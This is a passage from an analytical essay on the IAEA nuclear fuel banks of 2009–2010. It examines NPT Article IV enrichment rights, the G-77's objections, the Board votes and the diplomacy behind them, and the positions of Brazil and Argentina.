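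The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT did not treat every fuel assurance as unlawful. Its 2013 paper took note of the schemes that the Board had adopted and listed conditions for any others, including that they be economically viable, non-discriminatory and transparent, and that they leave intact each state's right to develop a full fuel cycle "if they so decide". The group would have had no reason to set such conditions if it thought that an optional bank in itself infringed Article IV.

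An offer that requires states to renounce enrichment, such as President Bush's in 2004, is a harder case. One argument against it rests on the word "inalienable". Pandey cites definitions of an inalienable right as one that its holder cannot surrender or give away. Taken literally, this would void any renunciation of enrichment, even one that a government made freely and in return for good terms. But a state can promise not to use a right and still have it, just as someone with a right to free speech can sign a confidentiality agreement. The literal reading would also be hard to reconcile with the non-aligned position, because a sovereign right to choose one's own fuel cycle policy must include the right to choose imports.

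A better argument depends on what a state is entitled to if it refuses the offer. Bush made his offer together with his proposed export ban. If Article IV entitles states without enrichment plants to a reasonable chance of acquiring the technology, he was proposing to withhold something they were owed, whether or not they took the fuel, and the package was closer to a threat than an offer. If they have no such entitlement, they could refuse the benefit without losing anything that was theirs. A government's view of the claim to technology therefore largely determines whether it sees the renunciation condition as pressure. This helps explain how American officials could call the offer generous while other governments called it an attack on their rights, with both sides reading Article IV in good faith.

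### What "erosion" could mean

The objecting states could concede all this and still argue that the banks would erode their rights over time. One way this could happen is through a change in the treaty's meaning. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters take account of the parties' later agreements about what a treaty means, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. If states accepted fuel banks for twenty years and no additional state built an enrichment plant, a lawyer might argue that the parties had come to understand Article IV more narrowly.

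This would be a poor argument as long as many parties kept saying the opposite. By repeating their position in working papers, the non-aligned states put on record that there is no agreement to narrow the article. The disclaimers in the bank's founding documents have the same effect, because a scheme that expressly preserves the right to enrich would be weak evidence that states had abandoned it.

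A voluntary measure can also become expected without any change in the law, once most states adopt it and governments start to treat those that don't as suspect. *Safeguards* (2025), a paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT, addresses this risk by demanding that voluntary confidence-building measures "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". No state has to sign an Additional Protocol, but in 2013 the non-aligned states objected that some suppliers had made signing one a condition of nuclear exports. A buyer can refuse to sign and look for another supplier, but there are so few enrichment companies that it has little choice if most of their governments adopt the same condition.

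The same could happen with fuel assurances. A supplier that offers a bank to any state could later sell reactors only to states that agree to rely on it. Neither bank's rules require or prevent this. ElBaradei had also said openly that he wanted multilateral control of all new enrichment as a later step, so I don't think the suspicion was paranoid.

Erosion may also mean that a right becomes politically harder to use. A government that wants to enrich can say that it does not trust foreign suppliers, but once a fuel bank exists, its neighbours can reply that it is insured against a supply cutoff and ask what the plant is really for. The government has then lost a respectable public reason for enriching, although enriching remains legal.

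Supporters of the banks cannot dismiss this effect, because it is close to what they hoped for. The banks work as a non-proliferation measure only if they influence some states' decisions about enrichment, and that changes how those states exercise the right, whatever the disclaimers say. Still, making enrichment politically harder does not violate a state's rights under Article IV, which does not entitle it to have its reasons for enriching accepted without question. The objection is better understood as one about bargaining power. States without enrichment plants would be giving up some freedom of action, and they could reasonably ask what the states with plants were giving up in return.

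### What the review conferences have agreed

Agreements among all the parties could settle some of this, and the parties try to reach them at a review conference held roughly every five years. The most useful text is Action 47 of the 2010 action plan, in which they agreed to respect each country's choices and decisions on peaceful nuclear energy without jeopardising its fuel cycle policies. They agreed to it in May 2010, between the Board's votes on the two fuel banks. Egypt cited Action 47 in 2023 to support each state's right to choose its own energy mix.

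Action 47 is the closest the parties have come to protecting states against pressure, but the protection is weak. It does not mention enrichment or define what counts as failing to respect a state's choice. Bombing a plant presumably would count, while offering cheap fuel presumably would not, especially if the supplier does not demand a change in policy. Supplying fuel only to states that renounce enrichment lies somewhere in between. A supplier can also claim that its own choice not to export centrifuges must be respected.

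The parties tried again in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. An early draft of the outcome document called for eliminating "undue constraints" on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Norway saw no clear justification for that sentence and asked to have it deleted. Canada objected to the implication that export controls were such a constraint. China wanted the conference to call for removing excessive restrictions, and Britain wanted the document to reflect the British view that there is no standalone right to enrich.

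The most ambitious proposal, from Cameroon, was that any national or multilateral measure limiting the right to peaceful nuclear energy should have to be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by the parties. This would have supplied much of what Article IV lacks, a real protection with a procedure for enforcing it. A fuel bank with a renunciation condition would have had to pass this review, while supporters of an optional bank could have argued that it limited nothing.

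Brazil and Argentina, two of the main objectors to the fuel banks, discussed only the wording on nuclear safety at that committee meeting. They preferred the 2010 phrase "appropriate and effective levels" to "highest levels", and Brazil explained that delegations disagree about what the highest levels are, especially when judging other countries' activities. This small drafting point comes from a familiar worry that a technical-sounding standard will give other governments a say in national programmes.

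Iran, speaking last, argued that enriching to 60 percent is not prohibited in itself because the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment. It also rejected any conditions on peaceful uses. The treaty does not contain a numerical limit, but that does not show that a given programme is peaceful, and 60 percent is far above what power reactors need.

None of these proposals became agreed text. The committee on peaceful uses finished its work procedurally, with deep differences unresolved, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then cut the draft from 93 operative paragraphs in one version to 45 in the next, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). On the final day, Viet announced that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

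A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, and the scope of Article IV was at most in the background. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused the sentence and objected that the draft no longer mentioned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The first draft had noted "grave concerns" about those attacks, but the conference president removed the reference from the next version (Arms Control Association, *Into the Final Week*, 2026). Iran also treated the attacks as an issue of peaceful uses, since it maintains that a right to peaceful nuclear energy means little if other states may bomb the facilities.

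Shortly before the conference, Goodman had called debates over nuclear rights "both bitter and pointless". He argued that statements of rights have no practical effect and that only text repeating the treaty without elaboration can win consensus. He was right about how hard consensus would be, but governments do use statements from past conferences. Iran's paper of March 2026 cited the final documents of 1985, 2000 and 2010 to support its claim to enrichment, and Britain presumably asked for its own interpretation in the text because it expected someone to quote it later.

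The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also failed, so the 2010 language is still the most recent that all the parties have accepted. The next review conference is in 2031.

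## What did the objecting states say was wrong with the fuel banks?

The objecting states had complaints beyond Article IV. When the Board of Governors first discussed concrete proposals for fuel banks, in June 2009, the G-77 (2009) presented a long list, ranging from the sovereign right to enrich uranium to the ownership of fuel designs. María de los Milagros Donna Raballo, an Argentine diplomat, delivered the statement. The group restated its position more briefly at four later meetings, the last in December 2010. By June 2010 it was speaking jointly with the NAM.

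ElBaradei addressed some of the complaints in advance, in his opening speech at the June 2009 meeting. The Secretariat, the IAEA's staff, replied to members' comments and questions in a memo of 28 January 2010, which Lewis posted in *More IAEA Fuel Bank Docs* (2011).

Most complaints were about rights or reliability. Some governments feared that the banks would make it harder for them to enrich uranium, and some doubted that the banks would deliver fuel they could use. The remaining complaints were about money and voting, and so about who controls the IAEA.

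### Rights: would the banks discourage enrichment?

The G-77 insisted that no fuel assurance should discourage states from developing or expanding their own fuel cycle capabilities. It also wanted the IAEA to keep promoting national fuel cycles through training and technology transfer.

The group had good reason to think that discouragement was the aim. Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply*, listed discouraging foreign members from developing enrichment themselves as one of the Russian enrichment centre's three prime objectives. He worked for the World Nuclear Association and was speaking to people in the trade, so he had less need to be tactful than a diplomat would. Horner reports that on the day of the December 2010 vote, NTI's co-chairman Sam Nunn said the danger would grow "beyond the tipping point" if every country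 interested in nuclear energy also pursued enrichment. Nunn said the new bank gave those countries an alternative.

In *IAEA Director-General Introductory Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2009) replied that the bank would provide a supply "over and above countries' existing rights" and that no state would have to give up developing its own fuel cycle. A few months earlier, he had presented his plan to put all enrichment under multinational control as the next step. He now said that plan was a different proposal and would need the agreement of all states in the context of disarmament negotiations, though he still called the bank and the plan "complementary".

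This answers the complaint that states would lose rights, but not the complaint that the fuel banks would discourage them from enriching uranium. No redesign could have removed that discouragement, because it was what the main sponsors were paying for. The sponsors could only promise not to put further pressure on states that wanted to enrich, and many governments did not believe them. Charles Curtis, then NTI's president, told Horner and Meier that despite the explicit language in the IAEA's documents, there were deep suspicions of a "first step to legislating a limitation".

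The G-77 was therefore right about what the sponsors wanted. That counts against the banks only if it is bad to steer states away from enrichment. The group thought each state should decide whether to enrich without outside influence, while the sponsors thought every additional enrichment plant made the world more dangerous.

Some states also suspected a commercial motive. In a 2010 study of non-supplier states' concerns, Yudin quotes Buyelwa Sonjica, South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, who warned against creating "another kind of cartel". Four firms then had about 97 percent of the international market, so the worry had some basis. But a stock of fuel for roughly one reactor core, on sale only in an emergency, would hardly strengthen those firms, and it would give their customers a small alternative source.

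### Rights: is "sensitive" a technical term or an accusation?

Officials often call enrichment a "sensitive" technology because it can produce material for weapons. The G-77 put the word in quotation marks, spoke of "alleged" sensitivity, and rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful technology on that ground. Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, who chaired the Board, said some members went further and questioned whether developing enrichment posed any proliferation risk. That September, Brazil's ambassador, Antonio Guerreiro, told the General Conference that nobody should become suspicious of a state for using an inalienable right (Horner and Meier).

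The Secretariat replied in its January 2010 memo that the label "sensitive" was not new. As Horner reports, it reminded members that the Board itself had called enrichment and reprocessing "sensitive technological areas" when it set safeguards conditions for the IAEA's technical assistance. This shows that the fuel banks' sponsors did not invent the term, but not much more, because the Board had been deciding how to supervise the agency's own help. A government can agree that a technology needs closer inspection without agreeing that other countries should do without it.

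The physics of enrichment makes it untenable to deny that the technology carries a risk. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president, told Horner that a state acquiring it need not have a "nefarious" purpose, but that a future government might misuse it. She added that wider distribution makes exports more likely to end up in the wrong hands. Both arguments also apply to existing plants, so the discrimination lies less in the word than in asking only newcomers to forgo the technology.

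ElBaradei's plan for multinational control would have removed that discrimination by restricting every state equally. But it would also have ended the national fuel cycles that the G-77 wanted the IAEA to promote. The group wanted all states to be equally free to enrich, and no change in the terms of a fuel bank could provide that.

### Reliability: could a reactor use the fuel?

The G-77 said that guaranteed low-enriched uranium "will not help the recipient states", because a country without a fabrication plant could not get fuel assemblies at short notice. The banks hold the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which has to be made into assemblies before a reactor can use it. The reactor's manufacturer normally owns the assembly design and the fabrication method, so another company cannot easily make them.

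The group was right about the gap, but "will not help" is too strong. Enrichment and fabrication are separate markets, as Yudin explains, so a state that has lost its enrichment supplier may still have a willing fabricator in another country. He also notes that the technology for making ordinary LEU fuel is not generally a proliferation concern. Suppliers therefore have much less reason to withhold it than to withhold centrifuges, and a state with enough reactors to justify the cost could build its own fabrication plant.

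In slides about fuel assurances, the IAEA suggested, as one remedy, contract clauses that would take effect in a crisis to "expand fabrication alternatives". Presumably the owner of a fuel design would agree in advance to let a competitor make it. Japan had proposed a broader system in which the IAEA would keep a database of each participating state's capacity to supply uranium, convert it, enrich it and fabricate fuel, and would match a customer in trouble with a supplier. The sponsors of the two banks could have added something similar, although reactor companies would have had to give up some control over their designs. The sponsors had not done so by the December 2010 vote, and in its *Statement of the G77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2010), the G-77 was still asking for a mechanism to ensure fabrication.

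In December the group also asked what would happen if carriers or transit states refused or delayed a shipment, and who would pay compensation. Even if a supply contract settled who paid, it could not force a port to accept the cargo. The group had reason to raise the problem, because ElBaradei had told the Board in June 2009 that refused shipments and customs delays were already holding up the agency's technical assistance.

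The banks offered nothing to owners of the many reactors that run on natural, unenriched uranium. The G-77 said this omission had to be addressed to dispel the perception that the schemes' real aim was to restrict enrichment rather than to provide a "technically viable assurance" of supply.

The omission of natural uranium reveals the sponsors' priorities, but it is poor evidence of a hidden purpose, because they had said openly that they were worried about enrichment, which reactors running on natural uranium don't need. The IAEA could still have stocked some. Rautenbach, in *New Framework for the Utilization of Nuclear Energy in the 21st Century*, had advised that the agency's Statute was broad enough for it to hold its own nuclear fuel, whether bought or donated. A modest reserve would have done little for non-proliferation, but it would have answered the complaint and made the assurance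 look less like a policy on enrichment.

### Reliability: who decides that a cut-off is political?

Under both 2009 drafts, a state could draw on the bank only if its supply had stopped for reasons that were neither technical nor commercial. The G-77 pointed out that a government which cut off a customer could easily claim technical or commercial reasons. That government might also try, inside the IAEA, to block the release of fuel. Yudin describes two past cut-offs. The United States suspended deliveries to India after its nuclear test in 1974, and the French enrichment company Eurodif refused to supply Iran. Iran calls Eurodif's refusal political, although Eurodif maintained that the contract had expired.

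The best reply is in the rules for the Russian reserve. Khlopkov explains in Yudin's 2011 volume that a claim would succeed if there was "prima facie evidence" for it and "no clear information to the contrary". The customer would not have to prove its supplier's motives, and the director general could release the fuel without asking Russia or the Board.

That largely answers the worry about obstruction. It answers the worry about false explanations less well, because the supplier's government might publish a plausible commercial reason that could count as clear information to the contrary, and the director general could not easily test it. Goldschmidt (2009) notes in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that fuel contracts typically leave such questions to a tribunal of three arbitrators, which can take months or years. A reactor may need fuel before the tribunal rules.

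Yudin suggested that fuel banks cover every interruption unrelated to non-proliferation, perhaps even commercial ones. A supplier would then gain nothing by calling a political decision commercial. It could defeat a customer's claim only by alleging a proliferation problem, which the IAEA is far better placed to judge than a contract dispute. The World Nuclear Association wanted banks to cover only political disruptions, arguing that the market had always coped with the rest. Its members would lose sales to a bank that supplied fuel too readily, but a customer that has to pay the full price in advance has little reason to prefer the bank to an ordinary supplier. The conditions the IAEA now publishes for its own bank partly match Yudin's suggestion, since they mainly concern whether the state can get fuel elsewhere.

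### Reliability: what if a state is only under suspicion?

The 2009 drafts excluded any state on which the Board was considering a "specific report relating to safeguards implementation". The G-77 called this neither acceptable nor credible. It said that some reports had merely responded to allegations, and that others had asked states to do more than the law required.

The group did not name any cases, but in his speech at the same meeting ElBaradei described one that fits. Israel had destroyed a building in Syria, and the IAEA was investigating allegations about what the building had been. ElBaradei acknowledged that without an Additional Protocol his inspectors had only a limited right of routine access, but he urged Syria to provide "full transparency" anyway. He also said the bank would be open to all states in compliance with their safeguards obligations. The draft criteria were stricter,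 because they excluded states whose compliance the Board was still discussing.

Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department, made the opposite criticism, that the criteria were too lax. If inspectors found undeclared nuclear material in a country and then placed it under safeguards, the agency could still report that no *declared* material had been diverted, and the country would pass that part of the test. Unless the Board had received a specific report, the country would remain eligible even with serious questions unresolved. Goldschmidt wanted to exclude any state in which the Secretariat saw signs of a possible proliferation concern, and would have preferred to require the Additional Protocol as well. Yudin warned that requiring the protocol would be too strict and would increase political tensions, since Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had refused to sign one.

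The G-77 had the better argument on this point. A state that has fallen out with powerful suppliers is most likely to face both a political cut-off and a safeguards accusation, so the exclusion could remove its protection when it most needs it. A supplier government that cannot stop the director general from releasing fuel to an eligible state may still be able to make that state ineligible by bringing a safeguards allegation before the Board and keeping it there.

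The sponsors could have excluded states only after a finding of non-compliance, or let the exclusion lapse after a fixed period without one, but they did neither. The first rule would still have excluded Iran, because the Board had found it non-compliant in 2005. The sponsors did tighten the rules in a way that many objectors wanted. Some non-supplier states had complained that the proposals did not explicitly require NPT membership or comprehensive safeguards. The final terms of the IAEA bank required comprehensive safeguards, which shut out India.

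### Who pays, and who decides?

In December 2010 the G-77 said that the bank should not be "merely" a "donor-driven decision". It said that contributors should have no influence on decisions about the bank, and that the IAEA should consult all members closely before taking money from non-governmental sources. Otherwise, it warned, outside influence might endanger the agency's independence. The group did not name NTI, but it was obviously referring to NTI's $50 million.

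A donor can influence an organisation by choosing what to offer it money for, even if, like NTI, it has no say over the bank's terms or who would get fuel. NTI's pledge also had a deadline, so the Board was working to a timetable set by a private foundation. The 150 million dollars pledged in all was almost twice the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund for 2008, which was 79.9 million. Governments that valued technical assistance above everything else the agency did must have found the comparison galling.

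The group made a sound procedural point in June 2009 when it said it was too early for the IAEA to accept the pledges. Yudin explains that, under the agency's rules, a donor must either leave the use of the money open or give it to a project that the competent body has already authorised. The pledges were specifically for the fuel bank, which the Board had not yet approved.

The G-77 was less consistent about donor money in general. At the same June meeting, it opposed moving the cost of managing nuclear security work to the IAEA's regular budget and said it was satisfied with a fund that relied on voluntary contributions. It was content to let donors pay for work it did not want to finance itself, even though it objected to their influence over a project it distrusted.

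The group also objected to the cost. In June 2009 it predicted "significant financial burdens" from setting up and running an IAEA bank, and said that even a fully donor-funded one would take up senior officials' attention while adding little value. It expected the Russian reserve to cost the agency less. The sponsors could reply that donors would buy the uranium and customers would pay to replace it, but that left the running costs. In December 2010 the G-77 asked for a full study of what would happen if donations ran short, including the cost of staff, and of the cost of applying safeguards to the stored material.

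These questions were reasonable, since the director general had just told the Board that the agency's budget was "entirely inadequate". Yudin, who favours multilateral schemes, suggested that if such projects multiplied, members might eventually pay for them through the regular budget, which is what the G-77 feared. The sponsors could have met this objection with a long-term budget and an endowment large enough to cover it.

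The group's last demand, that all members settle the matter by consensus in the General Conference, would have been the hardest to satisfy. In November 2009 the G-77 (2009) added that members should first agree on common principles that would apply to every proposal. The usual reply is that the Statute lets the Board decide such matters by majority vote. Consensus would also have let a few opponents block a scheme that most members wanted, and the IAEA's earlier committee on fuel assurances had failed to reach agreement in seven years.

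The G-77 had a better case about how the sponsors handled the Russian proposal. In June 2009 Feroukhi concluded that the Secretariat would help work out a conceptual framework as a basis for detailed proposals. The Board voted on the Russian reserve in November 2009, two months before the Secretariat issued its memo of answers. In June 2010 Feroukhi delivered the joint statement of the G-77 (2010) and the NAM, which complained that the Board had decided without a detailed discussion. She also said that some members, including sponsors of the proposals, had refused the two groups' request for a working group open to all. A working group with a deadline would have delayed the sponsors by a few months and removed a legitimate grievance.

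### Can a bank be both useless and a threat?

Better terms could have resolved most of the complaints about reliability and money, but they would have strengthened the complaint that fuel banks discouraged states from enriching their own uranium. A government has less reason to build an enrichment plant if it can count on getting finished fuel in any dispute than if it might get some uranium hexafluoride after an argument about its supplier's motives. The G-77 wanted an assurance that was more dependable but did not make enrichment less attractive, and no sponsor could fully provide both.

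The group's position on the banks as they stood could still be consistent. A bank could put pressure on national programmes without ever delivering a usable fuel assembly, because neighbours can cite it against a planned enrichment plant. The government then loses an argument for its plant, and gains some insurance in return only if the bank works.

This pressure only works if other governments believe the bank is sound, or can plausibly pretend to. A government under pressure could respond by citing the G-77's own list of defects, and the more obvious the defects, the stronger the response. The two complaints are therefore compatible in a moderate form but not at full strength, because a plainly useless bank would threaten nobody. Both would be justified if diplomats could credibly cite the bank but a reactor operator could not trust it. Yudin expected the banks to reduce the incentive to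 enrich only modestly, partly because the commercial market was already reliable, and if he was right, the threat was modest too.

The mix of complaints may also come from the way the G-77 writes its statements. A country with centrifuges will object most to the discouragement, while a country that imports all its fuel will object most to the gap in fabrication. A joint statement can include both complaints even if no single government makes both. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009) noted that India had reportedly led the opposition that June. India has never joined the NPT, so it could not claim the treaty right that the other objectors were defending.

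By December 2010 the G-77's emphasis had changed. The sponsors had added a guarantee of national rights to the proposal, and the G-77 reaffirmed its earlier statements in general terms but did not repeat its complaints about discouragement and the word "sensitive". It claimed a right to enrich more plainly than before and spent more time on fabrication, shipping, liability and staff costs. These practical doubts may have been sincere, and the guarantee may have done some good. Or the group may have found a more respectable way to delay, since a complicated project always raises more questions. A bank that guaranteed finished fuel assemblies would have helped show which explanation was right, but the Board never voted on one.

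## Who voted against the fuel banks, and why did other developing states support them?

The G-77 criticised the fuel banks in joint statements, but its members on the Board of Governors did not all vote the same way. Eight states, all developing countries, opposed the Russian reserve in November 2009. A year later no state opposed the IAEA's own bank, and two-thirds of the non-aligned states then on the Board voted for it.

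### The two votes

The Board normally works by consensus and does not publish its members' votes, so the lists come from diplomats who spoke to reporters. Horner reports that the Board approved the Angarsk reserve on 27 November 2009 by 23 votes to eight, with India, Kenya and Turkey abstaining. Azerbaijan was absent and later said it would have voted yes. *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal*, a note by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, names the same eight opponents.

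On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the IAEA-owned bank by 28 votes to none. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent. The table shows how the eight opponents of 2009 acted in this second vote.

| Voted against Angarsk, 2009 | Own enrichment at the time | IAEA bank, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Plant idle, restarted in 2010 | Abstained |
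| Brazil | Small-scale production | Abstained |
| Cuba | None | No longer on the Board |
| Egypt | None | No longer on the Board |
| Malaysia | None | No longer on the Board |
| Pakistan | Yes, including for weapons | Absent |
| South Africa | Old plants closed, studying a return | Abstained |
| Venezuela | None | Abstained |

None of the eight states that voted against Angarsk voted for the IAEA bank, so the fall from eight votes against to none makes the opposition look weaker than it was. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, and the other five were still members but abstained or stayed away. Eleven of the 35 seats changed hands between the two votes. The departing states had cast seven votes for Angarsk and three against, with one abstention. Among their replacements, nine voted for the IAEA bank and two abstained. Rotation therefore accounts for two of the five extra votes in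 favour. The other three came from India and Kenya, which had abstained on Angarsk, and Azerbaijan, which had been absent.

A European diplomat told Horner that the new membership was more "favorable" to the bank. It was, but the bank needed only a simple majority and would have passed under the old membership too. Even Angarsk would still have passed with all three abstainers joining the eight opponents. The change in members mattered more for appearances, since sponsors can more easily present a bank as the agency's common project if nobody has voted against it.

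The Non-Aligned Movement's members were divided from the start. Of the thirteen on the Board in November 2009, six voted against Angarsk, but Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mongolia and Peru voted for it. In 2010 ten of the fifteen then on the Board supported the IAEA bank, six months after the movement and the G-77 had jointly complained about how the sponsors pushed Angarsk through. Evidently some governments still wanted the fuel even though the complaint had been made in their name.

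### How the sponsors got their majority

The Board had considered both banks in June 2009 and approved neither. It customarily decides by consensus, so a determined minority can delay a proposal for a long time. Russia ended the delay over Angarsk by asking for a vote at the November meeting, the last before ElBaradei left office. Some countries reportedly withheld their support because they thought they had too little time to consider the proposal.

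The United States had spent the months in between trying to win over the sceptics. In August, according to a State Department cable, it told its embassies in Brasília, Buenos Aires, Cairo, Kuala Lumpur and Pretoria to begin a "listening campaign". Diplomats were to ask each government which practical problems worried it most and how it would fix them. The department planned a separate approach to India because its objections were unusual. American officials were hopeful because they thought non-aligned states had moved past rhetoric about rights in June and asked about issues such as liability and fuel fabrication.

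ElBaradei drew the opposite conclusion from the same debate. According to another US State Department cable, he told European representatives in July that he feared it had made the atmosphere worse. He wanted to keep the subject off the September agenda in case a new row set the project back further. His reading was probably better. India had intervened repeatedly at the June meeting, then walked out in protest at the chair's support for continuing the consultations. *Day 1* (2009), a US State Department cable about talks in Pretoria that August, records Abdul Minty, South Africa's special representative on disarmament, telling American officials that many other countries agreed with India and stayed only out of respect for the chair.

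By mid-November the United States had moved from listening to asking for votes. On 14 November, twelve days before the Board met, the State Department instructed embassies to seek support for Angarsk from every Board member except Cuba, and to urge any government that would not vote yes to abstain. State Department staff in Kyiv made their case on 16 November and went back with further points a week later.

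The embassies misjudged two of the main objectors. The U.S. Embassy in Pretoria's *South Africa* (2009) reports without comment that on 23 November Johann Kellerman, a South African foreign ministry official, said his government would look at co-sponsoring the Russian resolution, although it did not usually co-sponsor texts it had not helped to draft. Two days later Santiago Mourão of Brazil's foreign ministry called a decision "premature" and suggested a small working group that would include likely customers such as Malaysia. The Americans expected Brazil to abstain if most of the Board was in favour, because its foreign ministry disliked breaking consensus (US State Department cable of 27 November). South Africa and Brazil both voted no on 27 November.

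Kellerman may just have been polite. Mourão had also told the Americans that Brazil's ambassador in Vienna had ample authority to handle the matter, and the ambassador may have used it. Either way, the mistake is a reason to treat the cables with caution. They are the best source on what officials said in private, but they contain American summaries of conversations in which the other side had some reason to be agreeable. The evidence for a country's motives is stronger where an official said much the same thing in public.

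The sponsors prepared better for the 2010 vote. The European diplomat who spoke to Horner said the United States had lobbied hard and learned from Angarsk. Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said supporters had spent months explaining their reasons in order to build as broad a consensus as they could. The final plan is dated 26 November, only a week before the vote, but by then members had had the Secretariat's written answers for ten months. The leaked American cables stop in early 2010, so the record of this second campaign is much thinner.

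### Brazil: a plant to protect and an old grievance

Brazil had an enrichment plant at Resende, but its two power reactors still ran on imported fuel, according to NTI's *Brazil's New Defense Strategy*. In September 2009, Fabio Simão Alves, a foreign ministry official, told American diplomats that Brazil wanted to make the fuel for both reactors, for a third under construction and for four to eight more that it hoped to have by 2030. He said it might sell fuel abroad after that, although this was not yet a goal (U.S. Embassy in Brasilia, *Brazil*, 2009). Mourão had gone further in February, when he foresaw a joint venture with Argentina becoming the dominant fuel supplier to at least South America (U.S. Embassy in Brasilia, *Brazil Response to Inquiries About Views on Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 2009).

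Alves said Brazil's one red line was that the banks must not interfere with a country's right to develop enrichment and reprocessing. He did not claim that they would, but he wanted the point cleared up. His sharper objection was that the banks looked to him as if somebody had "designed [them] not to work". He asked what a country cut off by every supplier in the world could have done that the UN would not also have punished. The banks would have been closed to Iran and North Korea.

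Alves overlooks at least one case. The United States suspended fuel shipments to South Africa's Safari-1 research reactor in 1975 because of pressure from Congress, according to the Wilson Center's *Advance Warning*. The UN Security Council did not impose its mandatory arms embargo on South Africa until 1977. So domestic politics in one supplier country can stop fuel shipments without any UN decision. But South Africa was outside the NPT at the time and would have failed the banks' safeguards test, so the case is only partial evidence against his argument.

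Brazil's distrust of international control over nuclear materials is much older than the fuel banks. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the mining of uranium and thorium. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. Admiral Álvaro Alberto da Mota e Silva, who represented Brazil, opposed the plan. Brazil had thorium-bearing sands, and he saw that it would lose control of them while the United States kept its lead in knowledge. He wanted countries to receive technology in return for the nuclear minerals they supplied. The Soviet Union rejected the plan for other reasons, and it was never adopted. In the early 1950s Álvaro Alberto bought three centrifuges in West Germany, but the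 United States blocked their delivery.

This history makes Brazil's suspicion easier to understand, but it does not establish what motivated the government sixty years later. Brazil's ambassador in Vienna, Antonio Guerreiro, did not mention 1946 when he addressed the IAEA's General Conference in September 2009, but he expressed a view close to Baruch's. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2010), he saw merit in eventually placing all enrichment and reprocessing under some kind of multilateral control, perhaps through a future treaty banning nuclear weapons.

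Baruch's plan and Brazil's offer differed in the order of events. Baruch wanted everyone else to accept controls first and the United States to disarm afterwards. Guerreiro said it was unfair to ask countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons to accept more verification before there was at least a timetable for abolishing them. Brazil would put its plant under shared control as part of a bargain in which the nuclear powers gave up their arsenals. Nobody expected that soon, so Brazil gave up nothing by making the offer. Baruch's promise to dispose of American bombs at some later date had the same weakness.

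The defence ministry was blunter. General Marcelo Mário de Holanda Coutinho, its head of international affairs, told a visiting American ambassador in October 2009 that Brazil would not accept measures that would "penalize" it or "close the door" on expanding its nuclear industry. He could not reconcile other states' treatment of India and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the international rules, with their plans for Brazil. The U.S. Embassy in Brasilia's *Amb. Susan Burk Meets with Brazilians in Preparation for 2010 NPT Review* (2009) also reports that he thought Brazil's good record entitled it to "differential treatment".

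Holanda was therefore asking for an exception rather than equal rules. Mourão had taken a similar position in February. He said Brazil had been willing to let suppliers of enrichment technology demand an Additional Protocol from their customers, as long as they exempted Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's nuclear facilities through a joint agency. He added that support for this position was weakening inside the government.

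Brazil was willing to accept inspection but refused to take on more duties than it already had. During the Bush administration's push to limit fuel cycle technology, Ambassador Roberto Abdenur had said that Brazil would accept safeguards at Resende, according to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's Ambassador Discusses Nonproliferation*.

### Argentina: a market that seemed to work

Argentina's stated objection was more commercial. A week before the Angarsk vote, Gustavo Ainchil, who handled nuclear affairs at the foreign ministry, told an American diplomat that fuel banks might well solve some future problem but that he saw no hurry. "The market seems to be working pretty well," he said.

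The State Department had advised its embassies that technical ministries would probably be pragmatic, but in Buenos Aires much of the resistance came from them. Ainchil said that the nuclear regulator and the atomic energy commission were both critical, mainly because the country's nuclear industry feared that a bank would disrupt the world market to its disadvantage. He wanted much more detailed studies of the likely effects. The U.S. Embassy in Buenos Aires considered the industry's fear a more tangible worry than the loss of treaty rights (*Argentina Sees Fuel Bank Proposal as Interesting but Premature*, 2009).

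A reserve of 120 tonnes, available only in emergencies, was too small to affect the price of fuel. The industry's fear makes more sense if it concerned reactor sales. Argentina exports research reactors and was developing a small power reactor called CAREM, a type that an IAEA speech of 2010 described as particularly interesting to developing countries. A buyer who hesitates to depend on Russia for fuel has less reason to hesitate if a guaranteed reserve backs the contract. The bank might therefore help Argentina's larger competitors sell reactors. It might also help Argentina sell CAREM, which needs enriched fuel too. The net effect is hard to guess, so Ainchil's request for studies was not necessarily a delaying tactic.

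The bank also had little to offer Argentina as a customer. In 2008 the country had two power reactors, which supplied about nine percent of its electricity, according to *Argentina* (U.S. Embassy in Buenos Aires, 2008). Both were heavy-water reactors that run on natural or very slightly enriched uranium, so Argentina could expect no insurance for its existing plants to offset any risk it saw to its enrichment programme.

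Argentina's diplomats were also speaking for the G-77 until the end of 2009, and Ainchil described the group as full of suspicion. Argentina could hardly vote for a proposal just after reading out the group's objections to it. But it did not vote yes in 2010 either, when it no longer spoke for the group. After the second vote, Foreign Minister Héctor Timerman said that fuel banks should take account of "regional criteria", according to INVAP, the Argentine company that builds the reactors for export. He did not explain the phrase in the remarks INVAP reported, but it would suit a country that hoped to supply its region together with Brazil.

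### Egypt: no new duties while Israel stays outside

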